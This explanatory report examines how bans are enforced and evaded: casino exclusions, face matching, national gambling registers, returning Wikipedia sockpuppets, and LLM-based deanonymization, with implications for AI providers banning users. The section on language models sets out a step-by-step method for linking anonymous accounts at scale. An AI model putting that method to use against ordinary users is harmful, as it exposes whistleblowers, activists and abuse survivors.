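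Switzerland has more experience with imposed bans than most countries. Casino staff use checklists to look for signs of trouble and may ask a gambler for a salary or bank statement. If the gambler cannot show that the bets are affordable, the casino must impose a ban and share the person's identity with every other Swiss casino. Spouses and partners can also ask a casino to investigate. Lischer and Schwarz (2018) report in *Self-exclusion and imposed exclusion as strategies for reducing harm* that gamblers with financial problems must either accept a ban or exclude themselves. Some gamblers may therefore exclude themselves to avoid an imposed ban, which would make the self-excluded and banned groups look more alike than if everyone had chosen freely.

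To have an imposed ban lifted, a gambler must show that the reason for it no longer exists, prove sound finances and be assessed by a treatment provider. Having a legitimate way to return may reduce banned gamblers' incentive to sneak in, although nobody seems to have tested this.

A legal duty to ban gamblers does not ensure that operators do so. The German state of Hesse requires gaming halls to exclude people who show signs of addiction, but someone other than the gambler initiated only 1% of the 12,253 exclusions on its register. Staff responded appropriately to such signs in only 7% of the cases that Meyer and colleagues observed.

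### Checking everyone at the door

Swiss casinos do not rely on guards' memories. A national system checks the identity of every visitor and refuses anyone with a ban. Lischer, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, surveyed gamblers three times at six-month intervals and compared 33 who remained excluded throughout with 133 who never had a ban. The table gives the average number of times a month that the 33 gambled:

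| Type of gambling | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss casinos | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Licensed online games | 9.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| International online games, outside the ban | 5.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

Casino gambling fell by 96% among the excluded, compared with 23% in the group without bans. This is far stronger evidence that a ban can keep people out than anything from Canada or Tasmania. But the 33 excluded gamblers had kept their bans all year, and were probably more committed to staying away than the many whose bans were lifted. The pandemic also closed casinos for part of the study, although the researchers asked participants to leave those months out. The researchers did not report separate results for imposed bans, which made up only about a fifth of the exclusions at the start.

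Many of the excluded gamblers found other places to play. At the third survey, 30% of the 33 had used unlicensed gambling sites, and only 12% had stopped gambling altogether. Lischer and Schwarz found much more gambling elsewhere in interviews that three casinos held with gamblers who wanted to return. Of the 613 who answered a question about gambling during their ban, 60% had visited casinos abroad and only 12% had not gambled anywhere. People who want to return to a casino are presumably keener on gambling than excluded people in general, so the share who had not gambled would be higher in a representative sample. Lischer and Schwarz write that casinos just across the border regard barred Swiss gamblers as "a significant source of revenue".

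These results suggest that checking everyone's identity largely stops excluded gamblers from returning but doesn't stop them from gambling elsewhere. It also requires every harmless customer to prove who they are. Ladouceur and colleagues accept that universal checks would work but consider them contrary to prevailing values in North America, Australia and New Zealand. But when McCormick and colleagues asked excluded gamblers how to improve the programme in British Columbia, their suggestions included compulsory identity checks at the entrance and more use of facial recognition.

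### Facial recognition

Facial recognition appeals to casinos because it can recognise excluded gamblers from their photographs, as guards are supposed to do, without asking anyone for a document. Guards cannot memorise thousands of photographs. Several Tasmanian gamblers thought staff missed excluded people because they did not know the pictures, and one suggestion was for staff to study them for five minutes at the start of each shift.

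A facial recognition system converts each photograph on the exclusion list into a set of numbers called a template. When a camera captures a visitor's face, the software makes a template of it and compares it with every template on the list. If it is similar enough to one of them, the system alerts a guard, who looks at both pictures and decides whether to approach the visitor. The operator sets how similar the templates must be. Requiring a closer match reduces false alarms but misses more excluded gamblers.

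False alarms become more common as the list grows, because each visitor has more chances to resemble someone on it. If *f* is the probability that two different people match by mistake and *N* is the number of people on the list, the probability of a false alarm for an innocent visitor is roughly:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

British Columbia had nearly 6,700 people enrolled in a typical month in 2013–14. As a hypothetical example, if the software wrongly matched one pair in a million and a casino had 5,000 visitors a day, each visitor who isn't excluded would have a 0.7% chance of triggering an alarm. That would produce about 33 false alarms a day. If ten excluded gamblers also came in and the software recognised nine of them, nine of the 42 alarms would be correct. With a list as long as Switzerland's, which had 79,917 bans at the end of 2021, the same software would raise about 380 false alarms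 a day.

A guard can dismiss most false alarms by looking at the pictures, so few innocent customers need to be stopped at the door. An online service that blocked every match automatically would not have this safeguard. At the same error rate, a list of 100,000 banned users would wrongly match almost one in ten new users.

Missed matches are also a problem. A bad enrolment photograph or a marked change in appearance can cause a system to miss the same person every time, so repeat visits don't guarantee detection. If a system recognises 90% of excluded visitors, the chance of missing someone three times in a row is one in a thousand only if each visit is an independent chance to recognise them.

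A casino that stores faces also risks having its list stolen. The thief would learn who has a gambling problem and obtain face templates that could help identify those people elsewhere, and the victims could not replace their faces as they would a password. Ontario's public gambling operator responded by adopting biometric encryption, which binds a secret key to a face so that the casino does not need to keep a usable template.

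For example, suppose one bit of a key is 1, and the system repeats it five times, as 11111. Part of the gambler's face, reduced to bits, reads 10110. The system compares the two strings position by position, writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and stores the result, 01001. It then discards both the key and the face data. Someone who has only the stored string can learn very little about either.

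When the gambler returns, the camera's reading will differ slightly because of lighting or angle, perhaps giving 10010. Combining this with the stored string in the same way gives 11011. Most of the digits are 1, so the system recovers the correct bit despite the error. A stranger whose face reads 01100 would produce 00101, which gives the wrong bit, 0. A real key has many more bits, and a stranger would have to get all of them right to unlock the gambler's encrypted file.

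Biometric encryption protects the people on the list better than it protects other customers, whose faces the cameras still scan. The system checks each visitor's face against every stored record, so a longer list still means more false alarms. Excluded gamblers are not fully protected either, because someone who stole the records and the software could test a photograph of a job applicant, for example, to find out whether that person was on the list.

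## National registers that block gamblers from every licensed site

Gamblers who exclude themselves from one betting site can join another within minutes. To prevent this, Sweden and Britain each have a national register, and every online gambling company licensed in the country must turn away anyone who has signed up to it. The Swedish register identifies people by an official electronic identity, while the British one compares personal details.

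### How a company checks the register

Sweden's register, Spelpaus ("gambling break"), opened in January 2019. To join it, people need a Swedish personal identity number and an electronic identity such as BankID, according to the Swedish Gambling Authority's *FAQ*. When a customer tries to log in to a licensed gambling site, the company's system checks the register, and the company must refuse to let them play if they are excluded. Companies must run the same check when someone opens an account, and a separate one before sending anyone advertising.

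Since August 2026, under a regulation from Sweden's gambling authority (Spelinspektionen, 2026), a register check has counted as complete only once it shows whether the person is excluded. A company therefore can't let someone in when its query goes unanswered. Cyprus's National Betting Authority has companies keep a daily copy of its register to consult when the live one doesn't respond.

The check happens at login, so someone already logged in may be able to keep playing. The Swedish authority advises people to log out of all gambling sites when they exclude themselves. An AI provider that checked users only at login would have the same problem, since many people stay logged in to a chatbot for months.

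Britain's register, Gamstop, opened in 2018, and all licensed online gambling companies have had to use it since 31 March 2020. According to Gamstop, people who join give their name, date of birth, current and former postcodes, email addresses and mobile numbers, and two outside firms help verify their identity. When they try to use a gambling site, the company sends the details it holds to Gamstop's matching service, which compares them with those on the register.

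Licensed British companies must also verify their customers' identity, so an excluded gambler can't simply invent a name. But the details a company holds may differ from those on the register, perhaps because the person has moved or married. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, warns that even minor changes in these details can let an excluded person gamble, and Gamstop's *Terms of use* do not guarantee that the register will always block them.

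As with facial recognition, looser matching would catch more of these people but would also block more people who aren't on the register. Germany's register matches first name, surname and date of birth, according to GICNT, a gambling standards website. Suppose 10,000 adults in a country have the same first name and surname, their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, and 100 of them are on the register. There are about 21,900 possible birth dates, so around 45 of the other 9,900 would share one with someone on the register and be blocked. Requiring a matching postcode as well would spare nearly all of them but miss excluded people who had moved. Sweden avoids this trade-off because no two people have the same identity number.

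Neither system can stop people from gambling under someone else's name. *Illegal online gambling* (Gambling Commission, 2025) reports a December 2024 survey of 2,046 recent online gamblers, in which about 8% said they had at some point signed up to a gambling site with another person's personal or payment details. Among those with the most serious gambling problems, the figure was 37%. Gamstop's annual review (2025) describes a woman who put herself on the register so that her partner could not gamble in her name.

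The two registers also end exclusions differently. A Swedish exclusion of six months or less expires automatically, while a British one continues after its minimum period until the person asks to leave the register. The British rule gives people more protection from a sudden change of mind. One Swede told the Swedish Gambling Authority (2023) that they had gambled away 1.4 million, including the money for a house, on the day their exclusion expired.

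### How many excluded Swedes still gamble

In each of five Swedish studies, more than a third of excluded people said they had gambled anyway. The lowest figure was 38%, which Håkansson and Widinghoff found in 2020 among members of a company's survey panel. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, surveyed members of the same company's panel two years later and found 49%. The other three studies were a 2023 survey by the gambling authority; a study of patient records at a gambling clinic in southern Sweden (Håkansson and Åkesson, 2022, *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*); and a study that followed people who had gambled in the past year (Månsson, Wall and colleagues, 2021, *A Longitudinal Study of Gambling Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden*).

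| Study | Participants | Excluded people | Gambled while excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Håkansson and Widinghoff, May 2020 | Panel members who had gambled online at least ten times in a year | 65 | 38% |
| Månsson and colleagues, late 2020 | Mainly people who answered Facebook advertisements aimed at gamblers | About 18 | 61%, in the past month alone |
| Håkansson and Åkesson, 2021 | Clinic patients | 60 | 68% |
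| Håkansson and Komzia, May 2022 | Panel members who had gambled at least once in a year | 135 | 49% |
| Swedish Gambling Authority, spring 2023 | People who followed links from helpline, support group and government websites | 607 | 41% |

The rise from 38% to 49% is weak evidence that the register is getting worse. The samples were so small that chance could easily produce such a difference, and the second survey included occasional gamblers, whom the first left out. Both surveys also asked about any exclusion since 2019, so people surveyed in 2022 had had two more years to break one.

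Most of these samples probably make the register look less effective than it is. The panel surveys covered only people who had gambled in the past year, so they left out anyone who joined the register and stopped for good. If 40 of 100 excluded people stop for good and 30 of the other 60 gamble during their exclusion, a survey of current gamblers would show that 50% gambled while excluded, although the true rate is 30%. Clinic patients are an even more selective group, because people the register has helped to stop have less reason to seek treatment.

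The 61% found by Månsson and colleagues represents only 11 people. Their study lists 25 participants as excluded at the time, so about seven apparently did not answer the question. If none of those seven had gambled, the rate would be 44%.

Some people gambled without having to get round the register, because Spelpaus does not cover lottery tickets sold in shops, traditional bingo halls or the small casinos in restaurants. Of the 25 people in the 2020 survey who had gambled, nine had bought lottery tickets in shops. Online casino games are more worrying because they are the main problem for most Swedes who seek treatment. Håkansson and Komzia report that 82% of those who gambled during their exclusion played them. That figure represents 40 people out of about 49, although 65 had gambled. The other 16 or so apparently did not say what they had played. The 40 are 62% of all 65.

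In the authority's survey, 53% of people who showed signs of problem gambling had gambled during their exclusion, compared with 41% of all respondents. The authority estimates that about 37% of all respondents had used unlicensed sites. It reached this figure by assuming that excluded people who played casino games or bet online did so almost entirely with unlicensed companies. The assumption is reasonable, but it depends on Spelpaus keeping people off licensed sites, so the estimate isn't evidence that it does.

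The clinic records are better evidence because they usually show where the patients gambled. Of the 41 who had gambled despite their exclusion, 28 had used unlicensed websites and nine had used another person's identity or gone to unlicensed venues. The records don't show where the other four gambled. So no patient is recorded as having got into a licensed site under their own name. The group was small and came from one clinic, but the result is what we would expect if electronic identification works.

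### Why British figures range from 8% to 67%

British estimates of how many users turn to unlicensed sites differ far more than Swedish ones. In 2024 the research company Ipsos evaluated Gamstop and found that 75% of the users who responded no longer gambled online, while 8% had used unlicensed sites. In 2025 Deal Me Out, a gambling harm charity, put the share who had used unlicensed sites at 67%. In a newsletter for gambling companies, Gamstop (2025) objected that the charity had surveyed only 100 people, while Ipsos had surveyed more than 4,600.

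Sample size is not the main reason for the gap, because the two percentages answer different questions. The Gambling Commission's survey answered yet another:

| Figure | Who was asked | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4,651 Gamstop users | Using unlicensed gambling sites |
| 40% | 223 people who had gambled online in the past four weeks and had joined Gamstop at some time | Finding a way to gamble online on their own account while excluded |
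| 67% | 100 people who had used unlicensed sites and had experienced gambling addiction | Using those sites to get round Gamstop |

The figures from Ipsos and Deal Me Out could both be correct. About 600,000 people had registered with Gamstop, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025), and 8% of them would be 48,000. If those 48,000 made up 67% of the people with a gambling addiction who used unlicensed sites, that group would total about 72,000. Most Gamstop users would then have stayed off unlicensed sites, even though most addicted gamblers on those sites were Gamstop users.

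In an earlier evaluation, the share of Gamstop users who had used unlicensed sites depended heavily on which users were counted. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the national online self-exclusion scheme* (Clifford, Theobald and Arora, 2021) reported a share of 10%. Focus Gaming News' *10% of Gamstop users turn to unlicensed operators during self-exclusion* gives the numbers as 200 of 1,703 users, which is closer to 12%. But only 471 of the 1,703 still gambled in any form, and the 200 make up 42% of that smaller group.

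The gap between the Ipsos figure of 8% and the Commission's 40% shrinks in the same way. The Commission asked only people who had gambled online in the past four weeks, which excluded everyone who had stopped. In the Ipsos survey, about a quarter of the register's users still gambled online. If the 8% who used unlicensed sites were all in that quarter, they would make up roughly a third of it.

The rest of that quarter, at least 17% of Ipsos's respondents, still gambled online without reporting any use of unlicensed sites, even though Gamstop covers every licensed online gambling company. Some may have ended their exclusion or got past the matching, and others may have used unlicensed sites without knowing it. Many gamblers can't tell licensed sites from unlicensed ones. When the Commission's researchers asked people who had knowingly used unlicensed sites to name one, only 13 of the 34 who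 answered named a site that was actually unlicensed.

It is not clear how often Gamstop's matching fails. Clifford and colleagues did not ask users whether they had found ways round the register, because the question might have given others the idea. The Commission treats the 40% in its survey as a strong sign of unlicensed gambling, but the figure may include people who got into licensed sites because their details did not match those on the register. The British and Swedish surveys therefore can't show how much better electronic identity works than matching.

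### Who answers the surveys and who pays for them

Ipsos sent its survey to 175,000 Gamstop users, and fewer than 3% answered. As with the casino interviews in British Columbia, those who did may have been doing better than the rest. If 30% of non-respondents had used such sites, the true rate would be about 29%, not 8%. The true rate is unknown and could also be below 8%.

Deal Me Out's sample has the opposite problem. It covers people who already use unlicensed sites, so it can't show how many Gamstop users avoid them. Published descriptions of the sample are also inconsistent. SBC News (2025) reports that 300 adults were surveyed and attributes the 67% to respondents in general, while Gamstop says the figure comes from a group of 100.

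Gamstop has been independent of the industry since 2019, but it gets most of its funding from the fees that licensed gambling companies pay to connect to the register. It also commissioned both evaluations and benefits if they show that it works. Deal Me Out also receives funding from the regulated gambling sector, according to Focus Gaming News' *Alarming report warns UK gamblers turning to black market*. Deal Me Out argued in its report that too much regulation drives people to unlicensed sites, as many licensed companies do when they oppose new rules.

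The Campaign for Fairer Gambling, which opposes the industry, also paid for a study. The intelligence company Yield Sec carried it out and estimated that unlicensed companies took 9% of Britain's online betting market in the first half of 2025, up from 2% in 2022. Racing Post's *Illegal bookmakers now control nine per cent of UK market* reports that Yield Sec attributed all of the growth to the targeting of self-excluded people and under-18s. But Focus Gaming News' *New Gambling Survey of Great Britain shows stable market* reports that the Gambling Commission found no overall growth in people's use of illegal sites in the data it had by 2025. Both findings could be true if unlicensed companies earned more from the same number of customers.

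The low response rate and the choice of whom to ask are more serious problems than this funding, and they would remain even if a neutral body had paid for the research. The funding doesn't prove that any figure is wrong.

### Gambling outside the licensed market

A register can block an excluded person from every licensed site, but unlicensed companies do not check it. Some advertise themselves as "not on Gamstop" to attract people who want to gamble but whom licensed companies must refuse. The Racing Post's *False addresses, fake reviews and media sabotage* describes an investigation that found dozens of websites promoting casinos and bookmakers in this way.

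In interviews for the first phase of the Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling*, excluded people said they had found illegal sites through search engines and then received a stream of emails and phone calls. One woman, whom the Commission calls Harriet, had two months of her exclusion left when she went looking for somewhere to play. She later changed her phone number and email address several times, but the calls and messages continued. In the Commission's later survey, 55% of illegal site users who had joined Gamstop had found a site through social media, compared with 30% of illegal site users overall.

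Moving to an unlicensed site can leave a gambler worse off. Licensed British companies must follow rules on identity checks, payment methods and withdrawals that unlicensed ones ignore. SBC News reports that 61% of Deal Me Out's respondents said sites had stolen money from them when they tried to withdraw winnings. Ipsos found that Gamstop users who gambled on unlicensed sites were more likely to be suffering harm, but the sites may not have caused it, because people with the worst problems may look hardest for somewhere to play.

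Banks can block some of the gambling that registers miss. Most British banks let customers block payments to any company whose category code marks it as a gambling business. Removing the block usually takes 48 or 72 hours, which gives an impulsive gambler time to reconsider. But the block fails if a company uses the wrong code (Gamstop, 2024). Several Swedes in the authority's survey wanted banks to help enforce their exclusions. GamCare's *Talk Ban Stop Evaluation Report* (2026) found that people reported the best results when they used support and blocking tools together. Banks could do little about a banned AI user who moved to a free model, because there would be no payment to block.

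Like the Swiss register, the Dutch one can include people who did not ask to join. A relative or a gambling company can ask the authorities to add someone, and the investigation that follows takes at least six weeks, according to GICNT. That delay would be a serious drawback for an AI provider worried about imminent violence, although it could suspend the account while it investigated. A list shared among AI providers would need similar safeguards against mistakes, because one wrong entry could shut an innocent person out of every participating service.

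## Banned Wikipedia editors who return, and how they are recognised

Wikipedia does not require personal details, because exposure could threaten some contributors' careers or safety. It therefore usually lacks the photographs that casinos have of excluded gamblers and the names that gambling registers hold. When a banned editor comes back under a new name, moderators depend heavily on behaviour to recognise them. The 2022 study by Niverthi and colleagues is the most detailed account of how banned editors return and how well software can spot them.

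### How the researchers found returners

By March 2021, Wikipedia's moderators had confirmed 19,395 groups of sockpuppet accounts, each group run by one person or organisation. Niverthi and colleagues merged groups that shared accounts, leaving 18,707. The records did not show which accounts had replaced banned ones, so the researchers inferred this from the dates. They paired a banned account with the next account opened in its group, provided no other account in the group was banned in between.

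Suppose moderators ban a person's account A on 1 March and account B on 10 March, and the person then opens account C on 12 March and account D on 20 March. Only B and C form a pair, because B's ban was the latest before C appeared and C was the first account opened after that ban.

This rule gave 32,661 pairs. To stop a few persistent people from dominating the results, the researchers kept only the earliest pair in each group, which left 8,551. So about 46% of the groups included at least one return after a ban, and those groups averaged nearly four. In the other groups, the accounts apparently all overlapped in time.

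### How soon they returned and how long they lasted

Half of the replacement accounts, or successors, appeared within about 4 days and 20 hours of the ban. Others took far longer, and the standard deviation was 255 days. A service that compared new accounts only with those it had banned in the past five days would miss about half of such users.

| | Returner's first account | Its successor | Banned editors never caught returning |
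|---|---|---|---|
| Median time active | 18 days | 3.5 days | 4 hours |
| Median number of edits | 15 | 6 | 3 |

The typical successor account made fewer than half as many edits as the account it replaced, mainly because moderators stopped it sooner, though its edits came faster while it was active. Repeated returns can also cancel out this reduction. For example, someone who makes six edits with each of four successor accounts has made 24 edits, more than the 15 made with a typical first account.

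Of the 8,551 successors, 31.8% stayed active longer than the account they replaced. The owners of these longer-lived accounts swore slightly less than before and chose less similar usernames, but they went back to the same pages even more than other returners. The true share of long-lived successors is probably higher, because the data exclude any that moderators had not caught by March 2021.

The difference between 18 days and 4 hours suggests that people who have put more into a site are more likely to come back. If so, bans work worst on the most committed users. But part of the difference may come from how moderators detect returns. Someone who vandalises one page three times leaves moderators little to compare with a later account, so if that person returns, the records will probably show two unrelated vandals.

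### Predicting, spotting and matching

Banned editors who returned resembled their former selves most in which pages they edited. On average, the old and new accounts had both edited 12% of the pages that either had edited, compared with 0.01% for a banned account and an unrelated one. Their vocabulary overlapped by 12%, compared with 5% for unrelated accounts.

Niverthi and colleagues trained software on such clues, leaving out usernames, and tested it on later cases:

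| Task | What the software had to tell apart | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict who will return | Banned editors later caught returning, and banned editors never caught returning | AUC 0.78 |
| Spot a successor after three edits | Successors, and harmless accounts opened at about the same time | AUC 0.85 |
| Recognise a successor when moderators ban it | Successors, and other malicious accounts | AUC 0.90 |
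| Match a successor to the account it replaced | The right banned account, and about 49 other recently banned ones | MRR 0.97 |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen returner a higher score than a randomly chosen other user. Suppose two returners score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other users score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The returner scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a returner with another user, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect software would give 1.

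Moderators could use a score with an AUC of 0.85 to decide which accounts to look at, but they could not safely ban people based on it alone. If the scores of successors and harmless newcomers follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that catches half of the successors would also flag about 7% of the newcomers, who vastly outnumber successors on most sites. Niverthi and colleagues likewise recommend using these tools only for egregious cases and only to assist human moderators.

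The prediction task is harder because the software has data from only the first account. Most of its success came from the editing record, such as the number of edits and pages, which alone gave an AUC of 0.72. Writing style alone gave 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how near the top of a list the software puts the right answer. A correct account scores 1 in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/4 in fourth, and so on, and the MRR is the average of these scores. If the software ranks the right account first for two successors and fourth for another, the MRR is (1 + 1 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.75. Software would score 0.97, as in the study, if it put the right account first 94% of the time and second otherwise. Ranking 50 accounts at random would give about 0.09.

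The matching test was much easier than the real task, though, because the list had only about 50 accounts on it and always included the right one. Anthropic, the AI provider that makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. A provider of that size would have to search a far longer list, usually without knowing whether the new user was on it.

### The returners nobody caught

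The Wikipedia data include only successor accounts that moderators caught, so they can't show what share of banned editors return. The 8,551 returners make up 13% of the combined total when added to the 55,027 banned editors in the comparison group, but this is not a return rate because the researchers had removed about 1.3 million banned accounts from the comparison group, including known sockpuppets and accounts that Wikipedia had blocked automatically. Some of the 55,027 may also have come back unnoticed. The data also leave out people who moved their vandalism to another site.

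The data probably also overrepresent careless returners. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) explains that Wikipedia's administrators look for accounts that make similar edits to the same article, at about the same time and from the same network address. The two accounts in a confirmed pair would therefore tend to look alike even if most returners changed their habits completely. Software trained on those pairs learns to find the kind of returner that administrators already find. It may usefully do so faster, but its scores don't show how it would perform against people who have so far escaped notice.

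Recognising returning users matters more for AI providers than for Wikipedia. Vandalism is visible, so Wikipedia usually bans a returning vandal again for the new damage, even without recognising them. A banned chatbot user who asks only innocuous-looking questions on a second account may give the provider no reason to investigate unless it recognises them.

### Where Reddit's 10% comes from

The statistic that Reddit's moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders comes from a post Reddit published in 2020 about improved detection of ban evasion. Niverthi and colleagues cite the post but do not explain how Reddit counted the evaders moderators missed.

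The figure is a detection rate for the volunteers who run Reddit's individual communities, known as subreddits. Reddit's own systems presumably do better, because the company can see the email and network addresses behind an account and the volunteers can't. An AI provider is more like the company than the volunteers, because it can see its users' sign-up details and everything they type.

Reddit does not seem to have published a newer version of the figure. Subreddits banned over 4.9 million users in 2021, according to the Reddit transparency report cited in *AppealMod* (2023), but the report does not give the number who came back. If one in ten had returned that year and moderators had again recognised 10% of them, about 440,000 would have gone unrecognised. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that Reddit now uses language models to look for suspicious activity from the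 moment someone opens an account. According to Reddit, users saw 20% less spam in the first three months of 2026 than in the previous three months. This result covers only spam, and banned people who return to argue or harass may behave quite differently from spammers.

### Sockpuppets in nine discussion communities

Kumar and colleagues studied people who ran several accounts at once, so they could find sockpuppets without relying on moderators. Disqus, which runs comment sections for websites, gave them the full records of nine communities, including those of CNN and Breitbart News, with 2.9 million users in total.

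They first removed the 5% of network addresses that the most accounts used, since a whole office or even a country may share one, and the 5% of accounts that used the most addresses. They then treated two accounts as belonging to one person if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same address within 15 minutes of each other. This identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups. Nobody checked the result against the owners' real identities, so a couple who commented on the same news stories from one home could have been counted as one person.

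The accounts in a pair were recognisable mostly because they posted in the same comment threads, sharing an average of 6.6, compared with 0.3 for random pairs of ordinary users. They also voted on each other's posts far more often, and nearly always favourably. The two accounts wrote more like each other than like an ordinary user, so few people seem to have kept up a separate personality for each account.

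The software's AUC was 0.68 for classifying a single account as a sockpuppet or not, and 0.91 for identifying which of two accounts belonged to the same person as a known sockpuppet. Finding someone's second account is therefore much easier than recognising a suspicious account in isolation. This is encouraging for services that want to enforce bans, because they already have the first account.

However, the 0.91 score overstates how well the software works. Its best clues were about activity, including how often two accounts commented together, and the researchers had used the same kind of behaviour to label the pairs. Those clues also disappear after a ban, because a closed account can't post alongside its successor. The software's score of 0.80 using only the content and style of the posts is a better estimate of how well it might link a new account to a banned one.

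Second accounts also tend to appear early. In the typical pair, the second account began posting when the owner had written only 18% of the first account's eventual posts. Many people therefore have a second account long before anyone considers banning them.

In 403 of the 1,350 groups of accounts that Kumar and colleagues classified by display name, the names were nearly identical, so the owners were making little effort to hide. Moderators deleted 8% of these users' posts, the same share as for comparable ordinary users, and 11% of posts by people who used clearly different names. The researchers think that many wanted to keep their interests separate. Others have stronger reasons to use separate accounts. For example, an employee may write about a medical condition under one name and about work under another. Showing that two accounts belong to one person therefore doesn't prove wrongdoing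 unless the service has banned one of them.

### Recognition by language models

Both studies relied on clues that researchers had chosen in advance, such as shared pages or swear words. Language models can compare everything two accounts have written and link them through details that appear in both, such as working as a nurse in a small town, keeping snakes and brewing mead.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on Reddit users with long comment histories. They split each history into an earlier and a later part, removed a year of comments in between, and treated the parts as two accounts. They compare the task to linking an abandoned account to a new one. Their system works in four steps:

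1. A language model condenses each account's comments into a list of distinctive, lasting traits, such as a person's town, profession and hobbies.
2. The system converts the lists into numbers and finds the 15 later accounts most similar to each earlier one.
3. A language model chooses the best match of the 15.
4. Another model compares the proposed matches with one another and ranks them by plausibility, so that the user of the system can discard the weakest.

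With 10,000 candidate accounts, the system correctly matched 67% of users when 90% of its matches had to be right, and 38% when 99% had to be right. For 5,000 users, that means about 3,370 correct matches and 370 wrong ones at the 90% setting, and about 1,920 correct and 19 wrong at the 99% setting. An older method, which compared only the communities where people had posted, correctly matched 0.4% of users at the 90% setting. With a million candidates, Lermen and colleagues expect their system to match about 35% at that setting, although this is a rough projection from much smaller tests.

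All of those users had a matching account, which is rarely true of a service's new customers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the system would still find at least 9% of the accounts that had one, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct.

This estimate is much less certain than the others. It holds only if the system wrongly matches no more than about one in a million of the accounts that have no true match, and the researchers tested just 5,000 such accounts. Even if the system made no mistakes on those, its true error rate could be as high as about six in 10,000. At that rate, it would wrongly match more than 60 innocent people for every returner it found. The test shows that the system can search a large pool well when the person is in it, but not whether a service could safely run it on every new user.

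The two halves of one person's Reddit history are also easier to match than two accounts whose owner is trying to hide the connection. Matching is harder when there is less text. When the researchers matched people by the films they discussed, they identified 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A person who opens a second chatbot account for a single conversation may not reveal enough to be matched.

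Writing style alone seems to be useful mainly when there is known writing to compare it with. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built a system to identify who wrote unsigned news articles. Its list of 20 candidates included the true author 1.2% of the time when it searched the web, and 78% of the time when it had a database of known authors and their earlier articles. A service that keeps the messages of people it has banned has an equivalent database.

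Newer models can sometimes identify an author without earlier writing to compare against, because they learned to recognise some writers during training. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that a single text can be enough for the best models to identify its author, and that they do better with writers familiar from training. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (April 2026) reported that Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. This probably describes most banned users, so a provider would still need their old messages.

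A wrong identification can also point to a real person. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving three models an unpublished 125-word passage she had written. Claude Opus 4.7 named her correctly, but ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different well-known writer.

AI may also make people harder to recognise. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that texts varied 21–50% less in writing complexity after language models had polished them. Changing one's style used to take constant effort, but software can now do much of the work. A polished message still reveals the writer's circumstances and interests, though, which Lermen and colleagues' system mostly relies on. Someone banned over a fixation on a particular person or place may find it harder to stop writing about that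 subject than to change their style.

### The cost to everyone else's anonymity

A tool that can link a dangerous user's new account to the old one can also link the accounts of a whistleblower, an activist or someone hiding from an abusive partner. Such tools can also be cheap to run. In a test by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent with web access correctly named 67% of 338 people from summaries of their posts on the technology forum Hacker News, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These people had linked their accounts to their real names, and the researchers removed those links for the test, so more careful users would be harder to find.

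The agent also tried to identify scientists from partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, in which they told an AI interviewer about their work. It appears to have identified nine of the 33 who had discussed their past research. People tell chatbots about their jobs, families and health in similar detail, often more frankly than they would in public.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI providers could keep this ability to themselves by refusing to help other people use it, because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise, search or compare. Piper expects that a company will soon be able to paste a former employee's anonymous review into a model and learn who wrote it. Much of the loss of anonymity will therefore happen whether or not providers use these methods to enforce bans.

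Even so, a provider that used them would add to the loss. OpenAI and others already scan conversations for signs of violence, but that requires judging only what a message says. To recognise banned users by their writing, a provider would have to build a profile of each new customer and keep banned users' messages, perhaps for years. It could limit the intrusion by comparing new accounts only with those of the few users banned for the most serious reasons, and by having the software report possible matches without trying to identify anyone by name. A shorter list would also produce fewer false positives. But the provider would still have to analyse the writing of all its new users, nearly all of whom it has never banned.

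## What people and groups do after removal from Twitter and Reddit

A banned person who comes back may still do less harm than before if they lost something that takes time to replace, which on social media is usually an audience. The evidence comes from two kinds of action, and people often call both "deplatforming". When Twitter (now X) suspends an account, its owner loses it and all its followers. Members of a forum that Reddit closes lose a meeting place, but they keep their accounts and can post elsewhere on the site. Only account suspension is like an AI provider's ban, but researchers have studied forum closures with better comparison groups.

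### Suspended users on Gab and Gettr

Some people whom Twitter suspends move to Gab, a much smaller social network with looser rules. For *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021), Ali, Saeed and colleagues searched Twitter and Reddit for suspended accounts with the same names as 322,397 Gab users. Because two people can pick the same name, the researchers trained software to predict, with 94.5% accuracy, whether matching accounts had the same owner. They identified 3,074 Gab users who had been suspended from Twitter and 5,216 who had been suspended from Reddit.

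These people posted more per day on Gab than they had on the old site, but to far fewer readers. The Twitter group averaged 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab. Someone who posted twice as often to 167 followers would have about 4% of their former reach. The typical loss was probably smaller, because a few very popular accounts can dominate an average and the researchers had to rely on public archives, which probably overrepresent popular accounts. About 60% of the Twitter group became slightly less toxic on Gab, as scored by software, and 20% became much more toxic. The Reddit group became more toxic overall.

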